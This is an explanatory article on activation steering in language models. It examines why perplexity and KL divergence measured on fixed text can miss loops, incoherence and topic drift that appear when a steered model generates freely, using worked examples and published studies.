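# Fixed-text perplexity and KL divergence versus the quality of free generation after activation steering

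## What is measured on fixed text, and what in free generation?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate results of its computation, while it runs. The model's weights stay the same, so it returns to normal when the edit is switched off. Researchers use steering to push a model towards a topic, make it less toxic, or find out what a direction in its activation space represents. Steering can also make the writing worse. To measure the damage, researchers either score the steered model's predictions on existing text or let it generate new text and examine the result. Both methods can produce a number called perplexity, so they are easy to confuse.

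### Next-token prediction and the edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the tokens so far), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

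Between the prefix and the logits lies a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture of large language models, every token position carries a vector of numbers up through the stack, and each layer reads that vector and adds to it. The values of the vector at a given layer are the hidden activations. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries. The basic edit adds something to it:

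h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. When α = 0, the model is unsteered.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) build v by running the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting the second prompt's activations at one layer from the first's. With that vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, whereas the unsteered model had produced an insult. A vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at a strength of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to.

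Strengths can't be compared directly across methods, so a strength of 10 in one paper is not necessarily a bigger edit than a strength of 1 in another. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) show that many published edits fit one template, a scaled activation plus a strength times a bias, and differ mainly in how they compute the bias. Their own method moves each activation a fraction of the way towards a transformed value, and its strength is that fraction, from 0 to 1.

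### Teacher forcing and free generation

An edited model gives altered probabilities after any prefix. The two kinds of check differ in where the prefixes come from.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a fixed text from the tokens that precede it in that text. When it predicts the fiftieth token, it receives the text's first forty-nine, even if the edited model would have departed from the text at the third. Developers train language models this way, and evaluators score them this way on held-out text. Scoring takes little compute and involves no random sampling, so the same model gets the same score on the same text.

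In free generation, the model picks a token, appends it to the prefix, and predicts again from the longer prefix. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes the long-running worry about exposure bias: a model trained only on true contexts has to predict from generated ones, where early mistakes may accumulate.

Free generation also needs a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. Temperature changes the distribution before the draw by dividing every logit by a number τ. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. With τ = 10, the four words are almost equally probable.

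Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. As defined in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. With p = 0.75 in the four-word example, it keeps "all" and "the", whose probabilities add up to 0.77, and rescales them to 0.57 and 0.43.

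These sampling settings can hide damage from steering. Turner and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.3 with a frequency penalty of 1.0, which discourages loops by lowering the score of tokens already in the text. The figures they took from other groups for comparison came from runs with no such penalty and a top-p of 1.0. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used temperature 1.0, top-p 0.6 and a repetition penalty of 1.0, which in the usual implementation means no penalty. The same edit might cause loops under one of these set-ups and appear undamaged under another.

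### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T and a model that assigns probabilities q,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

The quantity inside the brackets is the average negative log-probability per token. This is called cross-entropy, and it is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The prefix often has to be cut for long documents. For example, the formula in *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which describes a Swedish language model, conditions each token on a sliding window of preceding tokens. According to the same paper, a difference of around 0.01 need not mean a better model.

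KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole distributions over the next token. With P for the unsteered model and Q for the edited one, after the same prefix,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) · ln( Q(w) / P(w) )

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Both are zero when the distributions match, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. The first weights each token by how likely the unsteered model was to write it, the second by how likely the edited model is.

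An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the prefix is "She filled the cup with".

| Next word | Unsteered model (P) | Edited model (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| milk | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Suppose also that this prefix occurs three times in a fixed text, followed by "tea", "tea" and "milk". The unsteered model's perplexity on those three words is (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.29)^(−1/3), or 1.92. The edited model's is (0.60 × 0.60 × 0.20)^(−1/3), or 2.40. Blind guessing among three words would score exactly 3. For the KL divergences,

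KL(P‖Q) = 0.108 + 0.108 − 0.030 = 0.186 nats

KL(Q‖P) = −0.092 − 0.074 + 0.599 = 0.432 nats

Nearly all of the edited model's error is the word "gravel", which it would write one time in five under plain sampling and never under greedy decoding. Perplexity on the fixed text reflects only the probability that "tea" and "milk" lost, so it would be the same if that probability had gone to "cocoa". KL(P‖Q) gives "gravel" almost no weight, because the unsteered model hardly ever writes it. KL(Q‖P) is more than twice as large, because it weights the word by how often the edited model would produce it. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is given.

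Schmidt makes the same point about whole sentences. When a model assigns probability to sentences outside the test set, its test log-likelihood falls by the same amount whether those sentences are good or malformed.

### Three quantities called "perplexity"

The formula needs a text and a model to score it, and studies of steering fill those two places differently.

| Quantity | Who wrote the text | Which model scores it |
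|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text perplexity | Someone else, usually people | The edited model |
| Output perplexity | The edited model | A separate model, without the edit |
| Self-scored perplexity | The edited model | The edited model |

Turner and colleagues report the first two in one paper. To measure fixed-text perplexity, they ran GPT-2-XL with a wedding steering vector on sentences from a web corpus, and scored only the positions where they had not added the vector. The steered model's perplexity was 0.875 times the unsteered model's on wedding-related sentences and 0.994 times on other sentences. A fall in perplexity means that the edit made that text more likely, as a wedding vector should for text about weddings, but it is little evidence of how the model would write. A rise is ambiguous too, because the edit may have harmed the model's general grasp of language or may only have moved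 the model away from the style or subject of the test text, as the experimenter intended.

To measure output perplexity, the same study used a different model, OpenAI's davinci-002, to score the steered text, and labelled the result "(dis)fluency". On continuations of 1,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, it rose from 8.9 to 13.8 for OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, and from 6.3 to 6.7 for Llama-3-8B. A rise means the text was less predictable to the scoring model, which can result from broken syntax, an unusual topic or an ornate style. A fall means the text was more predictable, which may make it smoother or just more monotonous. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of rewriting AI-generated prose in a human register, involved no steering. It reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69 for human reference text and 9.03 for rewrites by Mistral-7B, and treats the lower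 figure as a sign of over-smooth text.

Macocco and colleagues say they use an outside scorer because nobody knows in advance how an edit has distorted the model's own probabilities. But repetitive text can be easy for an outside scorer to predict too. They found low output perplexity both for fluent text and for highly repetitive text, such as that of a model steered towards the concept "carrot", which wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

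Self-scored perplexity is best known from work on unsteered models. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents and then score its own continuations. Human text scored 12.38. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, and 73.66% of its passages ended in a loop. Plain random sampling scored 22.73 and often produced gibberish. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 scored 13.13, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that decoding should aim for perplexity close to that of human text, as this did. *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on a decoding method that holds perplexity at a chosen level, reports that as the text grows, perplexity falls and the text becomes repetitive if sampling keeps too few candidate tokens, while perplexity rises and the text becomes incoherent if it keeps too many.

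Self-scored perplexity has an extra weakness for an edited model, because the edit affects both the generation and the scoring. If the edit makes the model confident in a repetitive loop, the loop gets very low perplexity. Even without an edit, confidence is a poor guide to correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves for a class of transformers that if a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

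Rodríguez and colleagues report both the edited model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and the perplexity that Mistral-7B gives to the generated text. On Google's Gemma2-2B, these measures rank two steering methods in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues' method raised Wikipedia perplexity from 13.98 to 14.69 but left output perplexity at about 6.7. A method that shifts activations by a difference of averages raised Wikipedia perplexity only to 14.21 but raised output perplexity to 7.59. Rodríguez and colleagues had chosen each method's strength by Wikipedia perplexity, allowing only settings that raised it by less than 1.

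Some studies, such as *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), report the relative change in perplexity between steered and unsteered generations, so both texts are the models' own. Because "perplexity" can refer to different measurements in this literature, it helps to check first who wrote the text and which model scored it.

### How a loop escapes fixed-text perplexity

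Take an invented prompt, "The ferry leaves at noon.", and two continuations:

- "Passengers should arrive early because the car deck fills quickly."
- "The ferry leaves at noon. The ferry leaves at noon. The ferry leaves at noon."

The first is the fixed text, and each of its ten words counts as one token. After the prompt, the unsteered model gives "Passengers" a probability of 0.32 and "The" 0.30. The edit changes these to 0.31 and 0.35 and leaves the predictions at the other nine words unchanged. The average negative log-probability rises by about 0.003 nats, so a fixed-text perplexity of 12.00 becomes 12.04. KL(P‖Q) at the one altered position is about 0.006 nats if the probabilities of the remaining words shrink in proportion. Most evaluators would call this edit harmless.

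Under greedy decoding, however, the edited model writes "The", which is now the most probable word, and "ferry" becomes a likely next word because the prompt has just used that phrase. Once the sentence has appeared twice, a third copy is even more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase grows with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried. The fixed text contains no prefix in which the ferry sentence occurs twice, so teacher forcing never shows what the edited model does there. Self-scored perplexity would be very low, at 1.11 if the model gives each token of the loop a probability of 0.9.

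### Repetition, incoherence and topic drift

Repetition is the easiest fault to count. Holtzman and colleagues count a passage as stuck when a phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times in a row at its end, within a limit of 200 tokens. This rule catches the ferry text, but it misses a passage that restates the same point in new words and one that loops for a while and then stops repeating.

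A text is incoherent when its sentences contradict one another or are unrelated, or when its words stop forming sentences. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text reads, so a paragraph can be fluent in every sentence and still be incoherent as a whole. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, plain sampling from a prompt about stranded whales produced text about a migration of "umidauda", a word that does not exist.

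In topic drift, the sentences remain well formed, but the text leaves its subject. Given the same prompt about whales, top-k sampling moved immediately to an unrelated event, and top-p sampling drifted from whales to birds. A reader might notice the fault only by comparing the later sentences with the prompt. In a steered model, drift is also hard to distinguish from successful steering, since a wedding vector is supposed to bring up weddings.

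## How can a small change per token spoil a long sample?

When a steered model writes 500 tokens, a slight shift in its probabilities has 500 chances to change which token is chosen. The shift can also lead the model to prefixes it would rarely produce without steering, as in the ferry example. Sequence KL, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts, includes both effects, but a score on held-out text doesn't cover the new prefixes.

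### From one token to a whole text

Write P for the unsteered model, Q for the edited one, and x<t for the prefix before position t. A model's probability for a text of T tokens is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x<T)

The sequence KL compares the two models over every possible text x:

KL_seq(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Because both probabilities are products, the logarithm splits into one term per position, ln( P(xₜ | x<t) / Q(xₜ | x<t) ). That term depends on nothing after position t, so the later tokens drop out of the average. For any one prefix, averaging the term over the next token gives the per-token KL at that prefix. An average over prefixes remains, and since P weights the texts, these are prefixes that P writes. With E for the average,

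KL_seq(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(·|x<t) ‖ Q(·|x<t) ) ], over prefixes written by P

KL_seq(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[ KL( Q(·|x<t) ‖ P(·|x<t) ) ], over prefixes written by Q

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, prove this chain rule for any two models that generate text token by token. The direction of a sequence KL therefore determines which model generates the prefixes and which model's probabilities weight the tokens. An evaluator can estimate KL_seq(P‖Q) from texts the unsteered model generated in advance, but needs texts from the steered model to estimate KL_seq(Q‖P).

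Held-out human-written text doesn't supply the prefixes that either the unsteered or the steered model would generate. Multiplying the average per-token KL(P‖Q) on Wikipedia by T would give KL_seq(P‖Q) if the unsteered model wrote exactly like Wikipedia's editors, but it doesn't. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large's plain samples were much less predictable than human text.

Perplexity on human text has the same gap. If D is the distribution that the human text comes from, the edit raises log-perplexity on average by

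( KL_seq(D‖Q) − KL_seq(D‖P) ) / T

This difference can be negative, as with Turner and colleagues' wedding vector on text about weddings. If the unsteered model writes the test text, D equals P, the second term is zero, and the rise in log-perplexity estimates KL_seq(P‖Q) per token. Even then, the text contains none of the prefixes that only the steered model would write.

These formulas describe plain sampling at temperature 1. Under top-p sampling, each model draws from a shortened list of tokens, and the steered model may keep a token that the unsteered model cuts. KL(Q‖P) between the shortened distributions is then infinite. A finite KL computed over the full vocabulary doesn't describe the top-p sampling used to generate the text.

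### How much can a small KL guarantee?

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on how differently two models can behave:

TV ≤ √( KL_seq / 2 )

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. The event can be anything a reader could check in the text, such as "it contains a loop". The inequality holds for either direction of KL.

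An average of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.01 nats over 100 tokens, which limits the distance to √0.005, or 0.07. So if the unsteered model loops in 2% of its 100-token samples, the edited model loops in at most 9%. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which gives a limit of √2.5, or 1.58. That limit is useless because no distance can exceed 1. At this rate, the limit stops being informative after 200 tokens, when the total reaches 2 nats. To keep the 0.07 limit over 500 tokens, the average could be at most 0.00002 nats per token.

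A useless limit is not evidence of damage, since the edited model may write just as well about something else. The useful limit holds only if its per-token averages come from prefixes that the correct model wrote, so an average of 0.0001 nats on Wikipedia text guarantees nothing about generated text.

### A loop that the fixed text never enters

Suppose that, at every token outside a loop, the unsteered model has a 0.0001 probability of entering one and the steered model has a 0.005 probability. Steering lowers the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor. Suppose also that neither model ever leaves a loop and that both make the same predictions inside one. These numbers are invented, but constant steering can cause such loops. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) mentions outputs such as "Since Since Since".

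On fixed text without loops, the edit multiplies the probability of each correct token by 0.995/0.9999, or 0.9951. Perplexity rises by about 0.5%, for example from 12.00 to 12.06. The per-token divergences are

KL(P‖Q) = 0.0001 · ln(0.0001/0.005) + 0.9999 · ln(0.9999/0.995) = 0.0045 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.005 · ln(0.005/0.0001) + 0.995 · ln(0.995/0.9999) = 0.0147 nats

In free generation, the probability of reaching token n without a loop is 0.9999ⁿ for the unsteered model and 0.995ⁿ for the edited one.

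| Length of sample | Unsteered samples that have looped | Edited samples that have looped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5% | 22% |
| 100 tokens | 1.0% | 39% |
| 500 tokens | 4.9% | 92% |

Over 500 tokens, KL_seq(P‖Q) is 2.2 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful upper bound on the total-variation distance. The actual distance is 0.87, the difference between 92% and 4.9%.

An evaluator who looked only at perplexity would almost certainly accept this edit. Rodríguez and colleagues, for instance, accepted strengths that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1, from a starting point of 13.98 on Gemma2-2B. If loops accounted for all of such a rise, the edited model could have a probability of nearly 0.067 of entering one at each token, and 97% of its samples would have looped within 50 tokens. Their perplexity rule alone would not have excluded this worst case, though nothing suggests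 that their edits came near it.

A harmless edit can produce the same scores. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "moreover" from 0.0001 to 0.005 and has no effect on loops. On fixed text that doesn't contain the word, perplexity and both per-token KLs are exactly the same as for the loop edit. The edited model writes "moreover" two or three times in 500 tokens, which few readers would mind. The sequence KL, KL_seq(P‖Q), is also nearly the same, at 2.3 nats for "moreover" and 2.2 for the loops. KL measures how much the model has changed, so someone still has to read the text to find out whether the change did any harm.

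### The effect on later tokens

Entesari and colleagues present a theory of how to choose steering vectors. At each position t, they add a separate vector uₜ to the activation just before the final matrix that produces the logits. They optimise these vectors to raise a reward, such as the score from a model of human preferences, while keeping KL_seq(Q‖P) low. To do this, they need the gradient of the sequence KL with respect to uₜ, which describes how the KL responds to a small change in uₜ. They prove that this gradient is the sum of two terms.

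The direct term is the effect of uₜ on the per-token KL at position t, averaged over prefixes that the edited model writes. For a small vector, the per-token KL is approximately

½ · uₜᵀ F uₜ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which depends on the unsteered model's probabilities at that prefix. This expression equals half the variance of the changes that uₜ makes to the logits, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount costs nothing, because the softmax cancels it. Two vectors of equal length can therefore differ greatly in cost.

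The suffix term is the effect of uₜ on everything after position t. A change in uₜ alters which token the model picks, and this token alters the prefixes from there on. The term is

E[ ∇ ln Q(xₜ | x<t) · L ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to uₜ and L is the sum of ln(Q/P) over all later tokens. In words, it is large when uₜ makes certain tokens more likely and the two models diverge strongly after those tokens. Anyone who wants to estimate it has to sample whole texts, and the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

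Entesari and colleagues therefore leave the suffix term out of their method and prove an upper bound on its size. The direct term shrinks in proportion to the size of the vectors, while the bound on the suffix term shrinks with the square of their size, so the direct term dominates when the vectors are small enough. The bound also grows with the length of the text, because it adds up over all later positions. Their result holds for small vectors and a fixed length, and they state that it guarantees nothing for large interventions. Interventions in practice are often large, as with Turner and colleagues' "Anger" minus "Calm" vector.

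The proof also depends on where the edit happens. A vector added just before the logits can affect later positions only through the token that the model picks. An edit in a middle layer can also affect them directly, because their computation uses the altered activations. Its gradient would therefore have an extra term, although the chain rule for sequence KL stays the same.

Entesari and colleagues use a simpler estimate to report how far steering has moved a model. They generate texts with the unsteered model, compute KL(Q‖P) at each prefix, and add up the results. They note that this sum differs from the sequence KL because it doesn't account for how steering changes which prefixes the model generates.

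### Exposure bias

Well before activation steering, researchers debated exposure bias, the worry that a model trained on human-written prefixes accumulates errors when it continues its own text. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) treat this as a problem of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Here the expert, or oracle, is an ideal source of text, and the loss at any prefix is KL(oracle‖model).

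Let ε be the average loss per token at prefixes that the oracle writes. Fixed-text perplexity tracks this quantity, because log-perplexity on the oracle's text is ε plus a constant. Let R, the regret, be the total loss over T tokens at prefixes that the model writes. Arora and colleagues bound it by

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

If the model does as well on its own prefixes as on the oracle's, then R is Tε. In the worst case, one error spoils every token after it, so an error at any of the T positions can spoil up to T tokens.

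The upper limit applies when the penalty for one step is at most 1. Arora and colleagues assume that their loss is an upper bound on this penalty, but they then measure regret in the loss itself. That loss is the average of a log-ratio and has no maximum, so the penalty for a single bad token can be far more than 1. The lower limit also rests on an assumption, that the model's own prefixes are never easier for it than the oracle's.

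Their experiment used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as an approximate oracle. They took 20,000 passages of 512 tokens from the same collection, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and let it continue to a maximum length of 512. Excess error is the percentage by which R exceeds Tε, and the repetition score measures how much a text repeats its own four-token sequences.

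| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition score | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.899 | 7,833 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.72% | 0.809 | 10,966 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.37% | 0.188 | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.156 | 25,225 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.37% | 0.169 | 26,251 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.71% | 0.222 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.027 | 28,739 |

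Beam search tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one, while top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. A caption in the paper gives the excess error for greedy decoding as over 70%, which conflicts with the paper's own table.

All six decoding methods used the same model, so fixed-text perplexity and any other score computed under teacher forcing would be the same for all of them. Their repetition scores, however, ranged from 0.156 to 0.899.

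The evidence for accumulating error is weaker than the bound suggests. Arora and colleagues describe total error as growing nearly quadratically with length. But with T at about 500, the upper limit is about 500 times the lower one, and an excess of 61% means the regret is only 1.6 times the lower limit. They also report that log-perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with average error per token but at only 0.4003 with regret per token. The first correlation is true almost by definition. Both correlations come from one model measured at different lengths, so they don't show how well perplexity would rank different models or edits.

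Text with low excess error can still be poor. Sampling at temperature 1.2 had the least excess error, but Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling often produced gibberish even at a lower temperature. The automatic quality measures in the experiment covered only repetition and range of vocabulary, and Arora and colleagues judged coherence from examples.

### The unsteered model as oracle

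For steering, the unsteered model is the obvious oracle. An evaluator has full access to its probabilities, whereas Arora and colleagues had to approximate their oracle's. Studies of distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, have already made a similar choice of oracle. *DistillLens* (2026) computes excess error with the teacher as oracle. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared the student's accumulated error on reference responses with that on its own responses, using 1,000 examples with responses of over 100 tokens. The gap widened as the responses got longer.

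Exposure bias in the strict sense does not apply to activation edits, because nobody trained the edited model. Schmidt argues that the name is misleading even for trained models. Learning from true prefixes follows directly from maximising the likelihood of the training text, so he sees exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood. With an activation edit, the mismatch is in the evaluation, because the evaluator scores the model on fixed prefixes while the user reads text that the model generated from its own prefixes. An edited model should also differ from its oracle, whereas a student should match its teacher, so the edited model's regret includes the change that the experimenter wanted.

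A more serious problem arises when the unsteered model would itself continue a loop. With P as the oracle, regret is the sum of KL(P‖Q) over prefixes that Q generates, so it differs from sequence KL in either direction. In the loop example, the totals over 500 tokens, in nats, are as follows.

| Who writes the prefixes | Total of KL(P‖Q) | Total of KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without loops | 2.3 | 7.3 |
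| Unsteered model | 2.2, the sequence KL | 7.2, the estimate of Entesari and colleagues |
| Edited model | 0.83, the regret of Arora and colleagues | 2.7, the sequence KL |

The edited model's own prefixes give the lowest figure in each column, even though 92% of its samples end in a loop. The two models agree inside the loop, so those tokens add nothing to the total. The regret is 0.83, below the supposed lower limit Tε, which is 2.2 here. The same problem could plausibly occur in practice, since Holtzman and colleagues found that loops reinforce themselves in ordinary models too.

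If the unsteered model can leave the loop with probability 0.05 per token, while the edited model still never leaves, KL_seq(Q‖P) rises from 2.7 to about 19 nats. The estimate from unsteered prefixes only rises from 7.2 to 7.4, because the unsteered model rarely writes a loop. The estimate was too high before and is now far too low. The regret becomes infinite because the edited model assigns zero probability to a token that the oracle sometimes picks.

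### Do models recover from a bad prefix?

The damage in the loop example is severe because the loops never end. If both models had a 0.05 probability per token of leaving a loop, 92% of edited samples would still enter one at some point in 500 tokens, but only 9% would be in one at the last token. Damage to a long sample therefore depends on the rate of recovery as well as the rate of error.

Some theories assume that a text cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error. A common argument gives each token an independent probability e of error, so a text of n tokens has probability (1 − e)ⁿ of containing no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this result is accurate only if errors are independent. A transformer attends to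 its own earlier output, and the paper cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), also known as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether a language model recovers from its own errors. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages written either by people or by the model itself. If errors accumulated, the continuations of the model's own passages should have been worse, and the gap should have widened with longer passages. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, the two kinds of continuation differed by about 1% or less, and the gap did not clearly grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens.

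Human raters agreed, giving the continuations 3.61 for quality after 60 human-written tokens and 3.59 after 60 tokens from the model, on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores for how well a continuation fitted its context differed by about 3%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have marked down continuations of the model's text for errors in that text itself.

In a further test, He and colleagues used a larger model to stand in for the true distribution and measured how far a smaller model departed from it. The departure was only 1% to 3% larger after the smaller model's own prefixes than after true ones, but almost 90% larger after prefixes with their words shuffled. The effect of the shuffled words faded, however, as the model kept writing.

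This is good evidence that ordinary errors need not compound, but weaker evidence about loops. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling, repeated some tests with top-k sampling, and used prefixes of at most about 100 tokens. Arora and colleagues let texts run to 512 tokens and found the worst repetition under greedy decoding and beam search, which He and colleagues did not test. In the loop example, only 0.6% of unsteered samples have looped by token 60, and averages over short texts can hide such rare failures. A loop also gives the model an obvious next sentence to copy, which a prefix of shuffled words does not. He and colleagues note that a model that ignored its context would pass their test.

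Newer work on unsteered chat models has found that errors can lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number each turn and add it to a running total. They planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and using larger models did not fix this. Accuracy also fell when the history had no errors, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the earlier errors.

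*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in earlier turns can mislead models even on problems where they were confident at first. For Gemma2 9B, accuracy on a problem with a clean context correlated at 0.30 with accuracy after two wrong turns, and at about zero after ten. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter that only went up by one, and it stayed accurate, unlike the running total that Sinha and colleagues tested. All these tasks have right and wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence about repetition or incoherence in prose.

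Recovery is also harder for an edited model because the edit stays on while it tries to recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while steering them towards unrelated concepts, such as body positions during a question about probability. Claude 4.5 Haiku judged the responses, looking for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right" and scoring each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1%. These figures exclude any recovery without an explicit restart.

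McKenzie and colleagues separated the effect of the prefix from that of the edit by giving off-topic text written by the steered Llama model to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Its restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The edit therefore led the model off topic and also made it less likely to return, so we can't assume that an edited model will recover as the unedited model studied by He and colleagues did.

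Another of their tests comes close to comparing clean and self-written prefixes directly. With no prefix, the steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance. When it continued an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, under the same steering, its continuation scored 30.4. Teacher forcing gives the steered model this kind of help at every token. The steered model's own text after a restart scored even higher, 54.5, but that score covers only episodes in which the text had already improved.

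These results are about topic drift at moderate steering strengths, with a repetition penalty to discourage loops. When McKenzie and colleagues increased the strength, the outputs degraded into repetition and the model recovered less often.

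## What do perplexity and KL on fixed text show about an activation edit?

Turner and colleagues ran an early perplexity test of an activation edit in 2023. They drew 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. Half of the documents contained at least one of nine wedding words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". They made the vector from the prompt "weddings" minus a blank prompt and added it at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL with a strength of 1. For each document, they averaged the log-probability of the tokens under the steered and the unsteered model. They then grouped the documents by how often wedding words occurred, averaged the differences within each group, and turned each average into a perplexity ratio. (The paper's formula has a minus sign outside the exponential, which would make every ratio negative. It presumably belongs inside.)

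The unsteered model was also run with "weddings" in front of each sentence to test whether the vector merely acted like an extra word.

| Perplexity ratio | Steering vector | "weddings" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector and the extra word helped about equally on wedding text, but the word raised perplexity on other text by 13%. Part of that rise may be because a stray word at the start of a sentence is odd.

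Turner and colleagues also measured how the vector changed the probability of individual tokens, using about 500,000 tokens from 500 documents. On average, "bride" became about five times as probable, and most of the other tokens with large gains were also wedding words. "Image" fell the most, by about 30%, and the tokens with the largest losses had no common theme. On a separate set of 29,774 factual sentences, the vector hardly changed how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions.

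This is good evidence that the wedding vector was well targeted, but it comes from one vector at a low strength. The researchers usually searched strengths from 3 to 20 for their other vectors. At a strength of 100, a related wedding vector made the model write "I don't know what i n the being of it", and the ratios above don't cover strengths that high. Steering also made the model worse at predicting runs of null characters, for reasons the researchers could not explain, but the test didn't measure this because they had removed such runs from the corpus. Few users would be affected by this side effect, but its absence from the results shows that cleaning a test text can remove evidence of damage.

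### What these scores do well

Scoring fixed text is repeatable and doesn't depend on the tastes of a human rater or an LLM judge. It also takes little compute, because the model can process a whole passage in one pass, so testing hundreds of thousands of documents is practical. The edited and unedited models predict the same tokens, so differences in text difficulty largely cancel out when comparing them.

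Comparing predictions on the same text makes very small changes detectable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used KL as one label for the side effects of steering. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction, and researchers can steer the model by adding one of these directions. Duan added a feature's direction at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages and compared the steered and unsteered predictions. The main labels were how consistently a feature changed the logits across passages and how many features it disturbed in a later layer.

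Duan tried to predict these side effects from properties of each feature known before steering. In GPT-2-small, the 32 features predicted to be clean and the 32 predicted to be messy both had an average KL that rounds to 0.000 nats. The groups still differed significantly in KL on a rank test (p = 0.0002). The messy group also disturbed more later features, an average of 15.1 compared with 12.1 for the clean group. These measurements come from single next-token predictions, so they don't show whether a reader would notice any difference.

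Measurements on fixed text are also sensitive to broad damage. If an edit halves the probability of every correct token, perplexity doubles. An edit that impairs the model's handling of syntax should raise perplexity on almost any ordinary text.

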